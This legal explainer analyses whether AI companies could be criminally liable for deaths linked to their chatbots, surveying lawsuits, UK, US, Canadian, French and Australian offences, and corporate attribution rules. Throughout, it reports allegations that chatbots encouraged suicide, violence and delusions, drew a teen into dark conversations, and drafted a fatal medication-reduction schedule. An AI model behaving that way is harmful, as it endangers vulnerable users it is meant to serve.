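# Corporate Criminal Liability for Deaths Linked to Conversational AI

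## Deaths linked to chatbots and how a company can commit a crime

Under corporate criminal liability, a court can convict a company of a crime separately from the people who work for it. Since 2024, families and public authorities have blamed chatbots, programs that converse with users in ordinary language, for contributing to suicides and killings. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A court cannot try a chatbot, so if current homicide law applies to these deaths, it applies to the company that built or ran the product, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself committed an offence.

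### How a chatbot reaches its user

A developer is a company that trains a conversational AI model and usually also runs the product built on it. The model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Staff then adjust it by rewarding some kinds of reply and discouraging others, while research leads choose the data and set the standard for a good reply. Safety teams, sometimes with outside testers, test the model with dangerous requests and report what they find. Executives decide whether and when to release it, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are any measures intended to stop the model contributing to harm, such as refusals, crisis referrals, age checks or human review. After release, software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some of them to human reviewers, who follow rules written by policy and legal staff on when to close an account or call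 the police. Hard cases can go to the company's leaders. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one did at OpenAI months before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Product managers and executives also keep changing the product. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter guardrails and parental controls (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

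People at the company therefore make decisions before and after every conversation, but ordinarily none of them reads a reply before the user does. This makes a homicide charge awkward, because a prosecutor would have to build it on choices about training, testing, release or monitoring, some of them made months before the death. *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (AFP, 2026) quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who thought the Florida case was both unique and tricky because "it was a product that encouraged this crime".

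### The deaths and the civil suits

In most of these cases, a user died by suicide or killed someone else. The claims about what the chatbots wrote and what effect it had remain allegations, because no court has yet tested them at trial.

The earliest suicide case to draw wide attention was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, a user of the companion-chatbot app Character.AI. The defendants contested the claims and later settled. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued the same company in Colorado in September 2025 over the death of their 13-year-old daughter, and that case also settled. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide, but OpenAI denies causing it. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit in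 which another mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer, alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them or alert anyone when the boy wrote of suicide in the spring of 2026. OpenAI has argued in the California litigation that ChatGPT is a service and so is not covered by the stricter law on defective products, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

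Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern homicides, because a single attack can leave many plaintiffs. The family of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut retiree, sued in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to her murder by her son. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Florida's investigation concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI says ChatGPT bears no responsibility. The Tumbler Ridge attack, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people, has led to at least 37 suits by survivors and victims' families, and British Columbia sued in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals involved to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with law enforcement over the two shootings that prompted a civil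 suit by Florida (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

At least one death fits neither description. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegation is true, she neither wanted to die nor meant to harm anyone, and the argument about her own choice would be quite different.

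By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits alleging psychological harm, injury or death, by Harrison Dupré's count. Thirty of those came from teachers and students who survived Tumbler Ridge, so the total reflects the number of plaintiffs more than the number of deaths. On 14 October, four more private plaintiffs and eight American states filed suits, bringing the total against OpenAI to more than 60. Many of the private cases are in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal reported 33 cases there at the start of December.

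The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each attorney general filed in their own state's courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the complaints share counsel and long identical passages. The states' central allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by assuring them that ChatGPT was safe while the product assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that users can easily get around some guardrails, that the company repeatedly released models with too little safety testing, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections",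 that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards.

These are consumer-protection cases, and their model is New Mexico's action against Meta, which brought $375 million in civil penalties and another $567 million in relief. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* suggests that the outcome may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product. A state could win on that ground without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would do little to establish homicide. The internal documents that such a case can force a company to disclose might help a prosecutor much more than the victory itself.

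A survey of court dockets up to 25 October 2026 found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The San Francisco cases were still under way in December. *Garcia* and three other family suits against Character Technologies were dismissed "with prejudice" in October 2026, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. The terms of the *Garcia* settlement are not on the docket, and no court decided who was at fault. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer under court supervision (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

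### How a prosecution differs from a lawsuit

The family or estate of the person who died decides whether to file a wrongful-death suit and on what terms to settle it. The state brings a criminal case, through a district attorney or attorney general in the United States or, in England and Wales, usually through the Crown Prosecution Service. A family's settlement does not bind the prosecutor, who can bring charges over the same death even if the relatives would prefer no prosecution.

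Public authorities also bring civil suits, so the claimant's identity does not determine whether a case is criminal. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June 2026 while the state's criminal inquiry continued. Civil claims can also use the names of crimes, although nobody can be convicted on them. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several plaintiffs, lists manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide among the allegations in its October complaints, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter.

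The standard of proof is much higher in a criminal case than in a civil one. A civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which American courts call a preponderance of the evidence and English courts call the balance of probabilities. A prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a jury's only doubt is about causation, and it thinks it 60 per cent likely that a chatbot's replies led to a suicide. That jury should find for the family in a civil trial but acquit the company in a criminal trial on the same evidence.

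Most serious crimes also require a blameworthy state of mind, but a civil claim may not. Under strict product liability, which many of the families plead, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A negligence claim requires only ordinary carelessness. Families who win a civil claim receive compensation, whereas the fine typically imposed on a convicted company goes to the state.

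### Recklessness, criminal negligence and gross negligence

Murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it. The argument about developers mostly concerns less deliberate kinds of fault, which are easiest to tell apart in an ordinary road death. For example, a woman is delivering parcels in her own van when the brakes fail at a crossing and she kills a pedestrian.

Suppose a mechanic had warned her that morning that the brakes could fail, and she drove anyway to avoid losing a day's income. She would have been reckless, because she knew of a serious risk and unjustifiably took it.

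Suppose instead that no mechanic had looked at the van. The pedal had been sinking towards the floor and the wheels had been screeching for weeks, but she never realized there was any danger. She was not reckless, because she did not see the risk. She may still be guilty of criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a serious risk when that failure departs grossly from what a reasonable person would do. Many American homicide statutes rely on either recklessness or criminal negligence.

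The same driver owes other people on the road a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. The test for the English offence of gross negligence manslaughter is whether she breached that duty so exceptionally badly that the breach deserves to count as a crime. She need not have known of the danger, although the mechanic's warning would make her conduct look much worse. Driving for weeks on screeching brakes might be bad enough, but being a few days late for a routine service would not be, even if it were careless enough for the pedestrian's family to win damages.

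For a developer, the equivalent of the mechanic's warning would be an internal report that the product was endangering users. The lawyers whom AFP consulted considered negligence and recklessness the most plausible charges, and noted that the law often treats them as misdemeanours, the less serious class of American offence. Tokson thought a prosecution without internal documents showing awareness of the risk was theoretically possible but difficult. The eight states cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers. That argument fits negligence, but to prove recklessness a prosecutor would need evidence that the company was aware of them. OpenAI says it works continuously to detect harmful intent and limit misuse.

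### Why a company can be a defendant

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, even though a company has no mind with which to notice or ignore a risk. In 1909 the US Supreme Court held, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, that Congress could make a corporation criminally liable for what its agents did in the course of their work. The United Kingdom has gone further by creating an offence specifically for organisations. Under a 2007 Act, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in its management causes a death. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started.

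No AI company appears to have faced a criminal charge over a death as of early December 2026. In late September, the Florida inquiry was still considering possible charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Earlier that month, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier had proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). A prosecutor certain of a conviction under existing law would have less need for a new law, although the proposal does not concede that existing law falls short. On 3 December, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*).

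Anyone who brought the first such case would have to prove fault, by identifying whose knowledge and decisions count as the company's own and showing that they were bad enough to be criminal. They would also have to prove foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm. OpenAI already disputes foreseeability in a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Causation may be even harder to prove, because in both main kinds of case the user acted last, and the company is likely to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app.

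A conviction could be legally sound and still do little to make chatbots safer. Tokson suggested that civil suits might push companies to design their products more carefully. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that prosecutions are no replacement for regulation, which he called "a much more sensible system".

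## Choosing an offence and a jurisdiction

After a user's death, a prosecutor could charge a developer with causing the death through very serious carelessness, or with helping or encouraging the user to die by suicide. To prove the negligence offence, the prosecutor must show that the company's failings helped cause the death, but not that anyone at the company wanted someone to die. An assisted-suicide charge requires proof that someone meant to help or encourage a suicide, although in England the encouragement need not have had any effect.

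Prosecutors have less freedom to choose a jurisdiction than an offence. They can apply only the law of their own country or state, and courts generally accept a homicide case if the victim suffered the fatal injury or died on their territory. The place of death therefore usually determines the jurisdiction, unless the authorities where the developer is based could also act. The table gives the maximum penalty for a company on each count, since a company cannot go to prison.

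| Offence | Main elements | Mental state | Can a company commit it? | Territorial reach | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | Management failure that causes death and grossly breaches a duty of care | None as such; conduct far below what is reasonable | Yes; only organisations can | Victim sustains the fatal harm in the UK | Unlimited fine |
| Gross negligence manslaughter (England and Wales) | Breach of a duty of care that causes death | Gross negligence, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Perhaps, through a senior manager, since June 2026 | Generally, fatal injury in England or Wales | Unlimited fine |
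| Manslaughter by culpable negligence (Florida) | Killing by culpable negligence | Close to recklessness | Yes | Conduct, fatal injury or death in Florida | $10,000, or double the gain or loss |
| Involuntary manslaughter (California) | Death from a minor unlawful act, or a lawful act without due caution | Criminal negligence | Yes | Offence wholly or partly in California | $10,000 |
| Negligent homicide (Model Penal Code) | Negligently causing death, other than by suicide | Criminal negligence | Yes, on narrow conditions | Conduct, fatal injury or death in the state | $5,000, or double the gain |
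| Criminal negligence causing death (Canada) | Act, or failure to perform a legal duty, that causes death | Marked and substantial departure from reasonable conduct | Yes | Real and substantial link with Canada | Unlimited fine |
| Involuntary homicide (France) | Carelessness or breach of a safety rule that causes death | Ordinary negligence, for a company | Yes | Any element of the offence in France | €225,000, or €375,000 for some deliberate breaches |
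| Industrial manslaughter (New South Wales) | Breach of a work safety duty that causes death | Gross negligence | Yes | Offence or its effect in the state | A$20 million |
| Encouraging or assisting suicide (England and Wales) | Act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide; no death needed | Intention to encourage or assist | Yes, through a person with that intention | Substantial part of the offence in England or Wales | Unlimited fine |
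| Assisting self-murder (Florida) | Assisting another person's suicide | Deliberate assistance | Yes, in principle | As for Florida manslaughter | $10,000, or double the gain or loss |
| Aiding, advising or encouraging suicide (California) | Aid, advice or encouragement to die by suicide | Deliberate participation | Yes, in principle | Offence wholly or partly in California | $10,000 |

### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

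Under section 1 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes someone's death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The prosecutor does not have to find one senior person who was personally guilty. *Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says they can add together the failings of several people. That would help in a case against a developer, where several teams share the decisions about a chatbot.

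The Act covers only certain kinds of organisation, including companies wherever they were incorporated. In a corporate group, the prosecutor must pick the right company. The company that trained a model may be legally separate from the one that contracts with British users, and a London subsidiary might employ only sales staff. The guidance allows charges against more than one company in a group if each had gross failings that separately contributed to the death.

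The company must also have owed the victim a duty of care of a kind listed in section 2. The list covers duties to workers, duties of occupiers of premises and duties to people in custody or similar detention. It also covers duties connected with construction and maintenance, the use of vehicles or equipment, the supply of goods or services, and other commercial activities. A chatbot fits most naturally under goods or services. The section covers their supply "whether for consideration or not", so free accounts are included. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would not help it here, because the list includes services.

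However, section 2 only selects from duties that already exist in the civil law of negligence, so the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a developer owes one to its users. The judge decides that question, whereas in a manslaughter case against an individual the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty. The judge must also disregard any common-law rule that would deny a duty because the victim accepted the risk. A developer therefore could not avoid the duty by pointing to a warning that the user had clicked past, but it could still use the warning as evidence that it took care.

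The breach must fall far below what could reasonably be expected, senior management must have played a substantial part in it, and it must have contributed more than minimally to the death.

In England and Wales, nobody can start a corporate manslaughter case without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service. Any Crown Prosecutor can give consent on the Director's behalf, and a bereaved family would need it to bring a private prosecution. Section 18 of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 prevents prosecutors from charging an executive with aiding corporate manslaughter, so they would have to charge the executive with gross negligence manslaughter instead.

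Prosecutions for corporate manslaughter are rare. The law firm Kingsley Napley's review of enforcement, *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), describes seven convicted organisations. In five of the cases, the dead were workers. Another involved a nursery that pleaded guilty after a 14-month-old child died in its care, so the offence can cover the deaths of people who use a service. None of the seven cases concerned software or a suicide.

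Prosecutors often add a charge under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect customers and other members of the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks created by their business. The Crown Prosecution Service points out that prosecutors need to prove only a risk of harm, and the defendant then has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. The difference mattered in 2025, when an Old Bailey jury acquitted an NHS trust of corporate manslaughter over the suicide of a young woman in a London psychiatric hospital but convicted it of a health and safety offence. A developer with no operations in Britain would be harder to prosecute under the 1974 Act, which mainly governs activities within Great Britain.

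### What section 28 means for a developer based abroad

Under section 28 of the 2007 Act, jurisdiction depends on where the victim sustained the harm that led to death, not where the company breached its duty. A developer that trains, tests and monitors its model entirely in San Francisco can therefore be guilty of corporate manslaughter if a user in Leeds suffers fatal harm at home. The Act does not apply if the user suffers the fatal harm in Lyon, even if all the developer's staff work in London. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a British holiday company whose customer dies overseas.

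The place of harm can be less obvious in a suicide. The official notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* compare section 28 to the rule for ordinary homicide, which gives English courts jurisdiction if the fatal injury happens in England. On that reading, the Act would not cover the death of a user who talked to a chatbot for months in Leeds but died by suicide on a trip to Spain. A prosecutor might reply that the harm began when the user's mental health deteriorated in Leeds, but the comparison with fatal injuries makes that difficult to argue.

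Even with jurisdiction, British authorities could struggle to bring a foreign company to court, obtain its documents or collect a fine. Investigators would probably have to request internal emails and test results through mutual legal assistance, the process by which states collect evidence for each other. They could not extradite a company, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' criminal fines. A developer with a London office and many British customers would still have good reasons to appear in court and pay, but a small company with no presence in Britain beyond its users might have none.

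The defendant's finances also affect the decision to charge. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that a prosecution can become academic if the company is insolvent, but says a prosecutor may go ahead anyway to mark the seriousness of the offence.

### A possible second route to manslaughter in England

Section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for corporations, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may have brought it back. Under section 250, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Kingsley Napley conclude that this could now make a company guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. Chambers and Partners' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls this the clearest illustration of the change.

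Neither commentary deals with section 20, which remains in force because it is not among the earlier provisions that section 250 lists as replaced. A company's lawyers could argue that the company cannot commit an offence that no longer exists for corporations. A prosecutor could answer that section 20 removed only the old common-law route to liability and that Parliament has since created a statutory one. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because section 250 covers any offence under the law of England and Wales, with no exception for manslaughter. Still, it would be risky to rest the first prosecution of a developer on this argument.

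Gross negligence manslaughter is attractive because it does not require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A family could therefore start a private prosecution, although the Director could take it over and stop it. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a note of a seminar for business lawyers, records a concern about "activist" prosecutions of this kind. But the prosecutor would have to prove gross negligence against one identified manager, which is the difficulty that the offence of corporate manslaughter was meant to remove.

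Section 250 is also weaker against a foreign developer. It does not apply if all of the conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have committed the offence had the conduct been its own. If a manager made every relevant decision in San Francisco, the company could argue that both conditions are met, relying on section 20 for the second. The prosecutor might reply that the chatbot's answers reached the user in Britain, so some of the conduct happened there.

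Prosecutors have also shown little willingness to bring this kind of case. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that they had brought no proceedings under the narrower rule that section 250 replaced, which covered economic crimes and had been in force since December 2023.

### Manslaughter and negligent homicide in American states

In Florida, manslaughter includes killing a person by "culpable negligence", according to the Florida Senate's *Chapter 782 Homicide* (2025). *Culpable Negligence in Florida*, a defence lawyer's guide, describes this as conduct of "a gross and flagrant character, evincing reckless disregard of human life". Florida's standard jury instruction is slightly easier for prosecutors to satisfy, because it includes defendants who reasonably should have known that their conduct was likely to cause death or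 great bodily injury. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison, so the charge is more serious than the misdemeanours that the lawyers consulted by AFP had in mind.

Florida also has an aggravated form of manslaughter for victims under 18, which carries up to 30 years in prison. But it depends on the state's child-neglect law, which concerns the failures of caregivers. A prosecutor would struggle to describe a chatbot company as a child's caregiver, particularly as Florida courts must resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused (Florida Senate's *Chapter 775 General Penalties; Registration of Criminals* (2026)).

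Florida prosecutors have charged a company with homicide before. In 1999 they accused SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, of manslaughter and murder over the 110 deaths in the 1996 ValuJet crash. The case ended when SabreTech pleaded no contest to a much lesser hazardous waste charge.

California is a practical choice because OpenAI and several other developers have their headquarters there. Involuntary manslaughter in the state covers a death caused by a minor unlawful act, or by a lawful act done without due caution. Releasing a chatbot is ordinarily lawful, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the lack of caution. Esfandi Law Firm's *California Involuntary Manslaughter Laws* explains that the conduct must create a high risk of death or serious injury that a reasonable person would have recognised and avoided. In 2025 a Californian appeal court confirmed that criminal negligence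 supplies the necessary intent even if the underlying act was lawful, according to Shouse Law Group's *Accidental homicide*. Pacific Gas and Electric's guilty pleas show that prosecutors can use the charge against a large company.

Individuals convicted of involuntary manslaughter in California face two, three or four years in prison (Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023)), but the ordinary maximum fine is only $10,000 for each felony. Florida has the same basic limit for manslaughter, but the fines provisions published by the Florida Senate let a court impose double the defendant's gain or double the victim's loss if that is higher.

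Many other states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for criminal law. The Code reserves manslaughter mainly for reckless killings. Its lesser offence of negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, so it looks like the natural charge against a developer that overlooked a serious danger.

However, the Model Penal Code rules out negligent homicide for suicides. Under section 210.5, causing someone's suicide is criminal homicide only if the defendant purposely causes it by force, duress or deception. In a state that has adopted this rule, even a grossly negligent developer would not be guilty of homicide over a user's suicide. Prosecutors could still charge negligent homicide if the user did not mean to die, as with the woman with epilepsy, if her parents' allegations are true.

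### Canada, France and Australia

Canada's Criminal Code punishes anyone who causes death by showing "wanton or reckless disregard" for the lives or safety of others, either through an act or by failing to do something the law requires. Despite the word "reckless", Canadian courts use an objective test, under which the conduct must depart markedly and substantially from what a reasonable person would have done. Under rules for organisations that took effect in 2004, after the Westray explosion killed 26 miners, a prosecutor can combine the conduct of several company representatives but must also prove a marked failing by a responsible senior officer. The fine has no upper limit. A death in Canada would normally provide most of the connection to the country that Canadian courts require for jurisdiction.

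France has the lowest threshold of fault in the table. A person commits involuntary homicide by causing a death through carelessness, inattention, negligence or breach of a safety obligation. If an individual contributed only indirectly to the death, the French Penal Code requires deliberate or especially serious fault to convict them, but it doesn't require this for a company. A developer would probably count as an indirect cause of a user's suicide. Ordinary negligence could therefore be enough to convict the company but not its managers, although the prosecutor would have to trace the fault to one of the company's governing bodies or representatives.

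French relatives can also start a criminal investigation by joining the case as civil parties. A foreign developer could not easily dispute jurisdiction over a death in France, because French law applies if any element of the offence occurred there. However, the usual maximum fine for a company is €225,000, which would have little effect on a large developer.

Australia's industrial manslaughter laws have much larger penalties, up to A$20 million for a company in New South Wales, but legislators wrote them for deaths connected with work. The prosecutor has to show a breach of a duty under work health and safety law. That duty can extend to members of the public put at risk by the work a business carries out, so it would clearly cover a shopper hit by a forklift. A teenager talking to a chatbot in a bedroom is in a different position, because the danger comes from a finished product and no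 work is going on nearby.

A prosecutor could argue that training and monitoring a model are also work, and that they put the teenager at risk. If a court accepted this, nearly every dangerous consumer product would come under workplace safety law, because making any product involves work. The separate duties of designers and manufacturers concern equipment, substances and structures for use at a workplace, so they would not help the prosecutor. These laws would fit better if an employer had given staff a chatbot and an employee died, although the employer would then be the more obvious defendant.

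### Offences of assisting or encouraging suicide

The English offence covers the broadest range of conduct. Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, as amended in 2009, a person commits the offence if they do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and intend to encourage or assist it. The defendant need not know or identify the person who might be influenced, and no one need attempt suicide. A prosecutor who could prove intention would therefore not have to prove what caused a particular user's death. The maximum sentence for an individual is 14 years, and here too the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution.

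Section 782.08 of Florida's statutes makes it manslaughter to deliberately assist another person in "self-murder" (suicide). It does not mention encouragement, so a company could argue that its chatbot's emotional or supportive replies, however harmful, were not assistance. The next section, on suicide for commercial or entertainment purposes, does mention encouragement, but it requires a "public act", so it does not cover private conversations.

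Section 401 of California's Penal Code covers anyone who deliberately aids, advises or encourages another person to die by suicide. A chatbot's replies could do any of these, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the company acted deliberately. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a Californian appeal court rejected a family's claim that the musician Ozzy Osbourne and his record company had violated section 401 through a song. The court held that the offence required active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide.

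That requirement is a severe obstacle to charging a developer. The intention must be a person's, whatever a chatbot's replies may appear to show. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, identify three states of mind that might make a developer criminally liable: intending the system to facilitate wrongdoing, knowing that criminal use was likely, and consciously ignoring a clear risk. Consciously ignoring a risk is not enough for the assisted-suicide offences.

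Suppose managers made a chatbot warmer and more agreeable to keep people using it, and ignored a safety team's warning about suicidal users. Ignoring the warning could be strong evidence of recklessness or gross negligence. Intent to encourage suicide would be harder to prove, because the managers' purpose was to keep people talking, and a company has no obvious commercial reason to want its customers to die. Even weak safeguards would help the defence, because trying to direct users to a crisis line, however badly, suggests that the company had no such intent.

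In England, a prosecutor could make the more ambitious argument that a developer intended its chatbot to encourage suicide. Juries may sometimes find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow and the defendant knew this. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may be virtually certain that some replies will encourage someone who is suicidal. However, a carmaker can be equally sure that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, and nobody would say it intends the deaths. The argument would be much stronger if managers knew that one version of a chatbot regularly encouraged suicidal users and chose to leave it running.

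### What favours each charge

For a death in Britain, corporate manslaughter is probably the best main charge against a large developer, wherever it is based. The prosecutor can rely on failures spread across several teams, and jurisdiction depends on where the fatal harm occurred. If the company also operates in Britain, the prosecutor could add a health and safety charge, so that a jury unsure whether the company caused the death could still convict it of exposing users to danger. Gross negligence manslaughter through section 250 is worth the legal risk only if the documents point to a single manager whose conduct was gross on its own.

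In the United States, a suicide in California would give prosecutors the strongest practical position against a Californian developer, because the defendant, most of the witnesses and the records would all be in the state. Florida's advantage is a more willing prosecutor. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes Florida as an especially active forum for claims about chatbots, but wonders whether other states will follow its lead. Florida prosecutors would have to prove something closer to recklessness, so they would depend more heavily on internal documents, many of which they would have to obtain from a company in California.

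Elsewhere, the choice depends on what a prosecutor hopes to achieve. A company's fault is easiest to establish in France, while Canada requires proof of much worse conduct but sets no limit on the fine.

An assisted-suicide charge makes sense only with unusual evidence, such as a message in which a manager approved replies that encouraged suicide. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code's rule on suicide, a prosecutor may have to prove deliberate encouragement, because gross negligence would not be enough. Some families already allege this in their civil complaints.

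## Proving that the company itself was at fault

A company can act only through people, so courts need rules to decide whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. These attribution rules matter most in a large organisation, where one person may know about a danger while someone else, unaware of it, makes the decision that exposes the public to it.

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a developer planned eight weeks of safety testing for a new model, but its head of product cut this to two weeks to launch before a competitor. The head of safety objected in writing that the team would not have time to test long conversations with distressed users. A tester had already reported that the model often stopped offering crisis referrals a few hours into a conversation, but no manager read the report. An analyst on another team knew that thousands of distressed users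 had conversations that long. The chief executive approved the launch based on a one-page summary that mentioned none of this. Three months later, a user died by suicide after weeks of long conversations with the model. Suppose also that a prosecutor can prove that the company owed the user a duty of care and that the rushed launch contributed to the death.

### The identification doctrine and the Herald of Free Enterprise

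For much of the twentieth century, English prosecutors could usually convict a company of a serious crime only through the identification doctrine. They had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, had committed the whole offence. Red Lion Chambers recount that in the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that a misleading offer on washing powder was not Tesco's own act, because store managers were not its directing mind.

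In March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and no officer checked that they were closed. The bridge had no warning light for the doors, and managers ashore had dismissed earlier requests for one. An official inquiry found that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

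When prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries with manslaughter, the judge accepted that a company could commit the offence. In 1990, however, he directed the jury to acquit because the evidence did not show that any sufficiently senior person was individually guilty. The English courts also refused to let prosecutors add several people's failings together to prove a company's guilt. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, found that 30 companies were charged with manslaughter under the old law and only eight were convicted, all of them small.

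The developer in the example would probably have escaped too. The chief executive was senior enough but knew almost nothing about the danger, so the one-page summary would have been the developer's best defence. The head of product knew more, but might not have counted as the company's directing mind. In *SFO v Barclays* (2018), the High Court held that even a bank's chief executive and finance director did not qualify, because they lacked full authority to make the deal in question. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, later pointed out that the directing mind test perversely made a company safer the less its board knew.

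### The senior-management test in the 2007 Act

The 2007 Act removed the need to find one guilty person, because the jury judges the company's combined failings. Senior management must still have played a substantial part in those failings, and the Crown Prosecution Service interprets "substantial" as more than trivial but less than total. The senior managers' own failings need not be gross, and the prosecutor need not prove that anyone was reckless or that there was a serious and obvious risk of death. But if someone senior was reckless, that would be strong evidence of a gross breach.

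When Parliament was considering the bill, critics worried that this test would still favour large companies. A parliamentary committee gave the example of a fatal failure by the management of one factory. If the company owned only that factory, it would be liable, but if it owned ten, it might not be, because the managers might not be running a "substantial part" of the business.

A developer would find it harder to use this argument about a launch. Releasing a major model affects most of the business, so the people who decide when to release it are very likely to be senior management. The argument would work better if a human reviewer had ignored a flagged conversation. The prosecutor would then have to trace the mistake upwards, perhaps to managers who understaffed the review team.

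In the example, a jury could combine the tester's unread report, the analyst's figures, the shortened schedule and the incomplete summary. This evidence suggests that the company had the information it needed but no reliable way of getting it to the person who approved the launch. That is a failure of management even if each employee made only a modest mistake.

The company's best defence would be that this was one bad decision. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that a one-off failure may not be enough. It cites the case against Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust over a woman's death after a caesarean section. The judge stopped that case for lack of evidence. A prosecutor would therefore want to know whether the company had cut testing before earlier launches, and whether it had any rule about who must read testers' reports.

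### How the 2007 Act has worked

By April 2021, prosecutors had charged 42 organisations under the Act and won convictions against 29, according to Roper. About 86 per cent of the convicted firms had a turnover of £10 million or less. Only one, CAV Aerospace, had a turnover above £50 million, which the sentencing guidelines class as large. Kingsley Napley describes seven later convictions, so the total is now at least 36.

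The government had predicted 10 to 13 additional prosecutions a year. Roper considers this an unfair benchmark because the government expressed its forecast as a share of workplace deaths, which then fell. On that basis, 40 to 60 prosecutions over the decade would have been realistic, and the actual number was at the bottom of that range.

Roper attributes the low count mainly to how the authorities handle deaths at work. Few police forces have much experience of corporate manslaughter, and the Crown Prosecution Service can prosecute more easily under health and safety law. In several cases against large organisations, it did not pursue the manslaughter charge after the defendant pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence. No one has brought a case under the Act in Scotland, although the same offence applies there.

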